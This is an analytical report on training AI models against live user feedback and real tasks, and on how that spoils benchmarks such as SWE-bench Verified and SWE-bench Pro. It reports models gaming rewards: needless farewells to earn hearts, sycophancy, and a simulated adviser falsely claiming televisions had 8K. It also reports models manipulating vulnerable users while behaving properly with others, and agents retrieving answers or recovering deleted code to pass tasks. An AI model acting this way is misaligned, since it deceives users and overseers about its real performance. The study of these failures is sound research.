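Some critics wanted a stronger response. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user feedback better, because the company trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of it. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, though only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with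 at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye to users who had not finished talking, and in one case it answered a series of unintelligible messages with repeated goodbyes. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

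The helpfulness score came from a model trained on experts' preferences, and Han and colleagues argue that experts may not represent ordinary users. A fall in that score could therefore partly mean that users want different things than experts do. But this doesn't explain the needless farewells, which hardly anybody would want.

Hearts carry some information, since new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. With the smaller weight, Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells and considered the loss of helpfulness acceptable. The amount of optimization mattered, as it did with the proxies in simpler environments.

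### Quick feedback or late feedback?

A user can react to a reply within seconds, but may not know for weeks whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise simulated customers, and compared immediate feedback with feedback given after the customer learned how the advice had turned out. In the shopping task, each customer wanted a product with a particular feature and had to ask the adviser which products had it. A purchase without the feature scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with less credit if a cheaper suitable product was available.

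When customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction while the value of their purchases fell below zero. One model falsely told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it. When the simulation showed customers what they had bought before asking for a rating, satisfaction and value both rose. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the adviser can influence. Once customers see what they bought, the adviser can't keep them from noticing that a television lacks 8K. The customers in training were language models, but people in a later study also made better choices with the adviser trained on delayed ratings.

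Late feedback has its own problems. If Cursor waited 30 days to see whether an edit survived, it could ship 144 new versions in the meantime at its fastest pace, and the feedback would apply to a model it had already replaced. Other programmers might also rewrite the code in that time for unrelated reasons. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to model than hearts.

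A developer can train on quick feedback and check the result against slower measures. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) compared Google's Gemini with a specially trained version in live use. With the specially trained version, the rate at which programmers submitted the model's code rose by 11% to 14%, and the rate at which that code survived, which is harder to fake than acceptance, rose by 16.8%. Quick and slow measures can also disagree. In Microsoft's Copilot test, dismissals fell, but the amount of suggested text that users accepted and kept also seemed to fall slightly. Neither result was statistically conclusive, but a team that tracked only dismissals would have missed the possible drop in kept text.

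Jackson and colleagues expect user feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer reactions, but each will be to a finished piece of work, which they think will make the feedback clearer. It will also be harder to tell which of the agent's many actions deserved the reward.

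Live training may well spread because it can cover work that is hard to simulate. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that a developer can give 1,000 agents identical copies of a code library but can't send 1,000 agents through Amazon's checkout. *Position* (2026) argues that a deployed system that mostly ignores feedback gives up improvements indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a framework, built by Princeton researchers, that learns from every reply. A correction such as "You should have checked the file first" specifies what the model should change, which a heart emoji cannot do. But the framework also treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction, and people repeat questions for other reasons.

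### Are real users harder to fool?

Cursor responds to worries about shortcuts by arguing that real users are less forgiving than a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done. Jackson and colleagues therefore regard each attempted shortcut as a bug report that helps Cursor improve the training.

This argument is good where users quickly discover a failure, as a programmer does when code won't run. But Cursor says its own monitoring caught the needless questions, and doesn't mention any complaints from users. Monitoring works in simulations too. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor caught a later version recovering deleted code from leftover files in simulated tasks. And Meta's users gave the most hearts to the version with the most needless farewells, while OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

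Users also can't report harm they haven't noticed. A programmer may accept an edit with a security hole that nobody finds for a year. A person who gets false medical advice may be grateful for it. Other harms fall on people who never use the model, such as a user's partner wrongly called abusive by a chatbot.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for some of these harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025, using another Claude model to classify them. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. Users gave conversations with the potential for such harm a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on those ratings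 could make such conversations more common. Moderate or severe potential for this or related harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which is some reason to trust live training more for Composer than for a general chatbot.

An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Suppose 10% of users normally give a thumbs-up, and manipulation raises the rate among the vulnerable 2% to 60%. The overall rate would rise from 10% to 11%, which an A/B test would record as a 10% relative improvement. To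 discover the manipulation, the developer would have to examine the conversations of the users who seemed happiest.

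## What can still measure progress once the tasks are trained on?

Before a new version of Composer reaches users, Cursor runs it on a benchmark of its own engineers' tasks. If Cursor also trained Composer on those tasks, Composer might get better at programming, but the benchmark would measure the improvement less accurately.

### Targets and instruments

A developer can train a model on a set of tasks, or keep them out of training and use the model's score to estimate how well it does similar work. Training on the tasks spoils this estimate, because the score then includes whatever the model gained from practising those particular tasks. If nobody has trained on them, a score of 60% means that the model can do about 60% of similar work. If practice could have added up to 25 points, the same score means that the model can do somewhere between 35% and 60%, and a rival model that scores 70%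 may be better or worse.

The best tasks for developers to aim at may also differ from the best tasks for measuring progress. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of pay to work out how much each benchmark item should count if developers work towards the total score. In the simplest case, the best weight is wx/(x + rs), where w is the value to society of doing better on the item, x is how easily developers can improve at it, s is the noise in the score and r is the developers' dislike of risk. If w is 1 and rs equals x, the item gets a weight of one half. If developers can't improve at the item with reasonable effort, x is close to zero and so is the weight, because rewarding the item would change little. A safety team might still want to test that item, since the first success on it would be important news.

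### Copied test items

Contamination is the simplest way for training to spoil a test, and copied items are hard to filter out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews the evidence that paraphrased items get past filters that look for matching text, and that items can enter the training data indirectly, through datasets that others derived from the benchmark. Training and test items may also share a source. In code repair, for example, two tasks from the same period of Django's history may overlap even if their descriptions don't.

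Careful developers check their training data for more than exact copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and items with the same meaning. Most developers publish no figures on this overlap. According to *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025), outsiders can't calculate them because they don't have the training data.

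Even if a search found and removed every copy of a test task from the training data, tasks that merely resemble the test would remain. Three of the benchmarks in that comparison were versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and the training was meant to improve a model's performance at such work.

### Practice on the same kind of task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this second kind of preparation "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. They compared 56 models on GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Among models given the same amount of computation in initial training, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

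They then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already practiced a lot. When the team gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models pulled ahead of the other older ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had.

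Memorized answers don't explain the result well. The usual method for two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, doesn't show the model a list of options, and newer models had no advantage when tested that way. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut their lead from 7 points to 1. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

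Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. They point to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban it, and other athletes began training at altitude too. Once every model had the same practice, the progress that newer models had made for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

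A good defence of training on consequential tasks is that the practice produces something of value, since people need a model that is good at repairing software, whereas nobody needs one that is good at multiple-choice questions. But if one model scores higher because it has practised more repairs, its lead is a poor guide to which model would be better at designing a new system, or at repairs after both had practised.

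Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried the remedy on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of pairs, up from 76%.

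This method needs a large set of practice tasks, and results can depend on which set the testers choose. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version that needs only one solved example. RL on that example teaches the model the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions repeatedly and earns a reward when an answer matches the one it gives most often, so this step doesn't use the correct answers. Several models built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had published scores that averaged 27 points above the original's. After every model had gone through the procedure, the gap nearly vanished, though a version trained to imitate a much stronger model kept a lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. But their procedure is itself practice in mathematics,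 so it may have improved the original model's reasoning as well as its familiarity with the questions.

Equal practice is hard to apply to the systems people care most about. It requires access to a model's weights, which leading companies keep secret, and Zhang and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters. It also measures what a model could do after preparation, while a company that wants to use a model without further training needs to know how it performs now. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is better for that purpose.

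### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had bad tasks as well as contamination. When OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, it had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in the tests or description of 59.4%. Some tests required a particular kind of fix, and 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for things the description never asked for. In one such task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

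OpenAI picked these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no agent can pass those honestly, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left room for only about three points of honest improvement. Heiner calls this limit a defect ceiling, and notes that a developer may not discover which tasks are broken until its model has solved the others.

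Contamination can raise a model's score above that ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests check for a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered Django adding this parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tests like this favor a model that has seen the original fix, because it already knows the required name.

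OpenAI tested Gemini 3 Flash and two other models for memorized tasks by having GPT-5 question each of them for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or repairs. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but we can't tell from it how many points of their scores came from memory.

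### The replacement and its faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had designed to resist contamination. According to Scale Labs, the public tasks come from libraries whose licences place strong conditions on reuse, and another set comes from startups' private code. When the benchmark launched, the best models scored about 23% on the public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

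*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the work. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but all the tests supply an email address. In another, the makers had copied tests from a buggy version of the program, so only a wrong answer passes.

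In eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then ran its own audit and published it in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgements 249 were broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

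These figures bound how much of the rise was genuine. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the best model's 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Broken tasks can account for at most 30 points, so the model must have earned at least 50 on sound ones. The best model eight months earlier earned at most 23 on them. The success rate on sound tasks therefore rose from at most a third to at least 72%.

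Some of that success came from looking up the answers. Hyrax (2026) reports a Cursor study in which Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the original repair, from the library's history or the web, in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The retrieved repairs accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently have done most of them without looking them up. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of this kind of copying.

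| Problem | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Did training cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | At least 16% of the benchmark | About 30% | No, the faults were there from the start |
| Remembered repairs | Found in all three models probed | Rarer, with no complete repair reproduced word for word | Yes |
| Repairs looked up during the test | Seen in some agents | 63% of one model's successes | Perhaps partly, if earlier training rewarded it |

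Training therefore explains part of the loss of SWE-bench Verified as a benchmark, though nobody has measured how much. It explains little of what OpenAI found wrong with SWE-bench Pro. The faulty tasks mattered less while scores were low, because a benchmark with 30% broken tasks can still distinguish a model that scores 23% from one that scores 45%. They became a serious problem as scores approached the top of the scale, and would have even if no developer had trained on similar tasks.

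### "Tests worth teaching to"

American schools tried something close to training on consequential tasks. In the 1980s, as states attached more consequences to test scores, teachers spent more time preparing pupils for the tests. According to an article from the teachers' union AFT, a popular response was to call for "tests worth teaching to". People hoped that if a test measured complex skills well, teaching to it would be good teaching.

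Researchers called the general idea measurement-driven instruction. *Should Instruction Be Measurement Driven?* defines it as what happens when a test has such serious consequences that it determines what teachers teach. Its best-known advocate, W. James Popham of the University of California, Los Angeles, called it the most cost-effective way to improve public education in 1987 and set out the conditions a good programme had to meet. Lauren and Daniel Resnick thought that new forms of assessment, which asked pupils to do more than pick an answer, could meet such conditions. In 1992 they claimed that these could be "positive tools in creating schools truly capable of teaching students to think", as quoted in a report from the research centre CRESST. *Is it true that “what you test is what you get”?* (Porter, 2016) reports that Lauren Resnick for a time put much of her professional energy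 into building tests that would be good targets. Heiner's call for measures worth optimizing applies the same idea to AI.

Kentucky put the idea into practice in the 1990s with KIRIS, a new state test that required pupils to write out answers and hand in portfolios of their work. The state promised money to teachers whose schools improved. A chapter from the Hoover Institution cites an estimate that the test cost at least $120 million in the 1995–96 school year. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject at every school level, with the largest in reading and mathematics.

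*The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 RAND study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether pupils had really learned that much. It compared KIRIS with outside tests, including the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that had no consequences for Kentucky's schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS, a very large gain for two years, but did not rise on NAEP. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times as large. Kentucky's teachers, surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge.

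A gap between two tests doesn't always mean that one is inflated, because pupils should improve more on a test that matches what their state teaches than on a general one. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* makes this point about Texas, where RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* had raised similar doubts. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, agree that real gains carry over only partly to another test, and say comparing two tests is useful only when the difference is very large. A fourfold difference is probably large enough.

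Kentucky's pupils did learn more in the end. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes a federal analysis that confirmed a real rise in reading scores between 1994 and 1998, even after allowing for pupils whom schools had left out of the test. Kentucky's reforms changed much besides the state test, so that test may not have caused the gains. But a school system could have both early score inflation and later progress.

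KIRIS is an imperfect precedent because nobody needed the pupils' essays for their own sake, so it was closer to a realistic exercise than to a consequential task. Still, it is evidence that resembling the work people want is not enough to protect a richer test from score inflation. It also shows the value of an outside test, because without NAEP, Kentucky would have had little way to tell how much of the rise in KIRIS scores was real.

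### New tasks

The most direct remedy is to test a model on tasks that nobody had written when its training ended. The new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare this year's score with last year's. AI developers can get around this by keeping last year's model unchanged and testing it on this year's tasks too, so that both models take the same test and neither has been trained on it.

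New tasks can still be too similar to the training tasks or too different from them. *GDPevo*, which uses business tasks, explains that a gain may come from reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires. If the training tasks have nothing in common with the test, the lack of a gain doesn't show that the model failed to learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads a set of rules across five training tasks and combines the same rules in new ways in five test tasks, so that a model has to learn the rules to benefit and can't just copy an earlier answer.

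Keeping tasks secret helps for longer, but a secret test can lose its value without any leak. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, points out that a developer may happen to buy a training environment that closely resembles somebody's hidden benchmark. Scores on secret tasks can also be hard to interpret. Morph, a software vendor, listed the best results in Scale AI's own standardized runs of SWE-bench Pro in September 2026 as 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, both from the same model. Developers report much higher public scores from their own runs. The ten-point gap in Scale AI's runs could mean that the model benefited from seeing the public libraries, or only that the startups' code used in the private tasks is harder to work on.

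Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids leaked answers in another way. It consists of mathematical problems that nobody had solved, each with a program to check solutions. No model can have memorized the answers, and the tasks are consequential because mathematicians want the answers for their own sake. But each problem is a fresh test only until someone publishes a solution, and Burnham says that finding suitable problems is the bottleneck.

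### How often a developer may look at the score

A developer can make a set of held-out tasks a less reliable measure of progress without training on them, by checking the score too often. Suppose a public leaderboard has 500 yes-or-no questions and reports exact scores. An entrant who knows none of the answers submits 500 sheets of random guesses. About half score below 50%, and the entrant reverses every answer on those sheets. Each sheet is now right slightly more often than not. A majority vote of all 500 sheets on each question will then score about 79%, even though the entrant has learned nothing about the subject. Keeping the best of 1,000 random sheets would give only about 57%.

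Two defences published in 2015 limit how much a developer can learn from each score. In the reusable holdout, designed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, a gatekeeper compares the model's score on its training tasks with its score on the held-out tasks. It reports only the training score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it reports the held-out score with random noise added. It can report held-out scores only a fixed number of times. The developer thus learns little about the held-out tasks unless its model has overfitted. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a simpler rule for leaderboards, which is to publish a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 50%, only about one in 80 of the random sheets above would get a new score.

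Neither defence works unless someone controls how often developers see their scores. Developers can run a public benchmark privately as often as they like. Even when an outside organisation runs the test, they may get many private attempts. Heiner cites research that found Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Limiting access to scores also doesn't protect tasks that are already in the training data.

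### Evidence from outside the benchmark

AI progress can be checked against an outside indicator, as Kentucky's was against NAEP. METR used one when it asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. Existing institutions can supply others. Burnham cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google submitted its model's proofs anonymously and the competition's judges marked them the same way as the students' work. The problems are new each year, and the organisers already pay for the judging.

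Outside indicators have weaknesses too. They tend to be slow, and many things besides a model's ability affect indicators such as the number of software releases. As Koretz and Hamilton found with schools, a gain on an outside measure may be smaller because the measure covers different things. An indicator can also become a target once it is well known, as users' ratings did for OpenAI and Meta.

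Combining many indicators makes it harder for a developer to train for all of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a leaderboard's own datasets as manipulation and studies how few of them a developer would need to train on to raise its model's rank. Using many datasets protects the ranking only if they measure different things. If training on one raises the scores on the others, a developer may need to train on very few.

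### What it costs to replace the tasks

Heiner has estimated what a good supply of new tasks might cost. Suppose a programming benchmark has 1,000 tasks that each take an engineer 60 hours to create, and an engineer costs $500,000 a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, an hour costs $250 and a task $15,000, so the benchmark costs $15 million. Replacing a third of the tasks each year costs another $5 million a year.

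The figures are hypothetical, and Heiner's employer, Surge, sells this kind of work, but they are still useful for comparison. The price per task is at least seven times what Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported for training tasks. But $5 million a year is half a percent of the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on training environments, so a large developer could easily afford it, though a university or a small testing organisation probably couldn't. A smaller organisation could buy 100 tasks for $1.5 million, but the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% would then be about 10 percentage points instead of 3.

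Replacing a third of the tasks each year may also be too slow. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, and at that pace a developer might need a new $15 million benchmark every year. Repairing old tasks is cheaper. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours on repairs, which would cost about $100,000 at Heiner's rate, but the repaired version still had shortcuts in nearly a quarter of the tasks that Rajan sampled.

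Burnham and Epoch AI colleague Tom Adamczewski are fairly relaxed about rising costs. They expect good measurements to become more valuable as AI becomes more capable, and they already use AI to build benchmarks faster, which Adamczewski guesses doubles the speed. OpenAI found that AI agents could detect faulty tasks that would once have been impractical to find. Heiner is more cautious about using AI to write the tasks, because testing what models can't yet do requires knowledge they don't have.

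### Does someone who only wants the work need a measure?

A defender of training on consequential tasks might reply that none of this matters to someone who only wants the work done. A Django maintainer can read a repair, try it and decide whether to accept it without knowing how the agent scored on 500 old bugs, or whether skill or memory raised the score. If agents produce more good repairs after training, the training has succeeded, and losing a benchmark matters little by comparison.

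This is right for anyone who can easily check each piece of work and reject what is bad, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. But people have to make many decisions about a model before it does the work. A company has to choose a model before it knows how well the model will do, and a hospital can't try one on patients to find out whether it is safe.

Developers face the same problem when they decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the company developed the benchmark as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The ability to do software engineering tasks without human help was a key part of what the policy then called a "Medium" risk of model autonomy. In its later audit, OpenAI says that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed results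 can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Outsiders also relied on the scores. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced that it would track the benchmark partly to ground discussions of AI safety.

A spoiled score can distort these decisions in either direction. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can do at least half of a certain kind of work. If a model scores 60%, but up to 25 of those points may come from practice on the test tasks, its actual ability may be well below the limit and the safeguards may be unnecessary. Now suppose nobody has trained on the tasks, but 16% are impossible to pass. A model that scores 45% has passed about 54% of the rest, so it is over the limit, but the developer would release it without the safeguards.

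## Is it benign to make a model better at a task that is itself dangerous?

Suppose a developer avoids every problem described so far, and a test kept out of training confirms that the model has improved at its task. Anyone who can use the model can then do that task better, whether it is repairing software or breaking into computers.

When a task is dangerous, people might hope that Goodhart's law applies. Suppose training raises a model's score on a set of break-ins from 30% to 80%. An attacker gains little from the model if it only memorized solutions and the score overstates its skill, but gains a lot if the model learned the skill and the score is accurate. The better the argument for training on consequential tasks holds, the more real capability the training produces, for harmful uses as well as good ones.

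Open Philanthropy had such tasks in mind when it asked for benchmarks in 2023. It wanted to forecast when agents would be able to do the following:

- replace or outperform people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market
- steal or destroy billions of dollars, kill thousands of people, or develop and spread weapons such as bioweapons, if they aimed to
- greatly speed up research, especially AI research, by automating the steps that had been holding it back

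A good measure of a skill is easy to turn into a training task, even though measuring the skill doesn't create it. Open Philanthropy's request describes an experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 tried to phish a volunteer. The agent researched the person, wrote a reasonable email and made an unconvincing web page. Open Philanthropy suggested awarding partial credit for steps like these, which would give earlier warning of dangerous skills but also make the task easier to learn by reinforcement learning.

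### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme at Open Philanthropy, expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. Benchmarks might reveal commercial uses and so attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs and training methods faster. Cotra considered this harmful, because the world isn't ready for very powerful AI, but thought the benefits were larger. If powerful AI was close, good measurements could convince people of it. They would also make it possible to require precautions once models reached certain capabilities.

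Before launching the request, Cotra asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI whether it would do more good than harm. Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any of several well-meaning people can take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. A survey could show whether most informed people would rather stop the project.

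Of the 30 people who answered, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 also said their first instinct was to feel torn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who had no idea. Soares thought such tests had a good chance of creating a false sense of security and missing the real issues. Even if the tests worked, Soares saw no workable plan for what to do once they found dangerous capabilities, and preferred to work on hard limits on capabilities immediately.

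Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive, depending on how much research into more capable agents the spending would fund or encourage. Spending $5 million to train a leading model on a wide variety of games seemed bad to him, but he thought training runs under about $1 million were probably good on balance. The AI researcher Jonathan Uesato was positive, and was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, because they are less directly useful for improving models in general.

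The survey is good evidence that others shared Cotra's support for the project. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, 25 of the 47 recipients were in favour. But one critic objected that Cotra had chosen the recipients, had a lot of influence over funding in their field, and had not made the survey anonymous. Some people may have been reluctant to tell a funder that its plan was harmful. The survey also recorded predictions made before the benchmarks existed, so it can't show what effect the benchmarks had.

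### Grants to professors who build agents

In 2024, another critic pointed out that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents themselves. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, one of the creators of the original SWE-bench. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for Graham Neubig's benchmark of web tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Neubig had also co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was an open-source software agent.

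Open Philanthropy refused to fund proposals whose main aim was a better agent. But it required every project to test at least one agent on its new tasks, and expected that some would improve agents along the way. Max Nadeau told applicants in a webinar that most of the effort should go into measurement, though they would need a fairly capable agent to show what existing models could do.

One person who replied to the critic thought a funder could easily tell whether it had received a good benchmark, which limits the risk of paying for something else. They also thought developers would otherwise aim at a comparable benchmark, so a new one would do little to change what developers aim for but could greatly improve public understanding. Even so, this person was mildly sceptical of the grants and expected underwhelming results.

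The criticism shows that the people who measure agents are often the people who build them, but not that the grants made agents better. This overlap is hard to avoid because designing a test that challenges strong agents requires knowledge of them. The two grants came to about $1.6 million, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on training environments. But a cheap benchmark can have a large influence. SWE-bench came from a university, and leading companies later used a version of it to advertise their models.

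### Is an earlier warning worth a faster arrival?

Supporters of shared measurement think governments and companies can't prepare for a capability they haven't noticed. Many rely on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take some action, such as pausing training or improving security, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) points out that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on such a commitment. Such a commitment only works if someone can tell when the model has reached that level.

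Others worry that a public benchmark speeds up the capability it is meant to warn of, by giving every developer the same goal and a quick way to compare methods. Whether the benchmark is still worthwhile depends on how much sooner the capability arrives and what people do with the warning. Suppose that without a benchmark, a dangerous capability would arrive in 36 months and people would notice 6 months beforehand. With a benchmark, it would arrive in 33 months, but people would have 15 months' notice. If preparing takes 12 months, people would be ready only with the benchmark. If nobody acts on the warning, which is what Soares feared, the benchmark would only make the capability arrive three months sooner.

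Governments have at least used the measurements. British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release with two benchmarks that Coefficient Giving cites, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for cybersecurity. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release with open weights, which anyone could download and modify. CAISI is the American government's AI testing centre. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test based on 41 security holes in the Chrome browser. K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and it helped with attacks without refusing.

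Moonshot released the weights anyway. The test gave defenders some idea of what attackers would soon have, which is useful, but it didn't make K3 any safer.

### Would developers have trained on this work anyway?

If developers would have trained on a dangerous task without a public benchmark, the benchmark can't have sped them up much. The evidence that they would have is strongest for AI research. Coefficient Giving notes that developers have strong economic incentives to make models better at it, since that would speed up their other work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028.

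Developers also have good reason to train on ordinary professional work, because customers pay for it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once. Few domains have a well-known public benchmark, so developers evidently find or make most of the tasks themselves.

The case is weaker for large-scale destruction, because ordinary customers have no use for bioweapons. A detailed public benchmark of the steps involved could therefore help a malicious group more than a company, so the reason to keep it secret is stronger. Hacking is in between, because companies also pay people to find security holes.

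None of this rules out a smaller effect. Scores on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, which could mean that developers worked hard on that benchmark or that models were improving at programming in general. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare progress on tasks that have a popular benchmark with progress on equally difficult and valuable tasks that don't. For now, it seems likely that public benchmarks have sped up AI research only slightly, because companies already have such strong incentives to pursue it.

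### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot took a different approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company found its model got steadily better at exploiting security holes with more training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

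It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Each task gave the model a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed security hole, such as one in Linux. To succeed, the model had to make the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. The scores for K3 and the DeepSeek model come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

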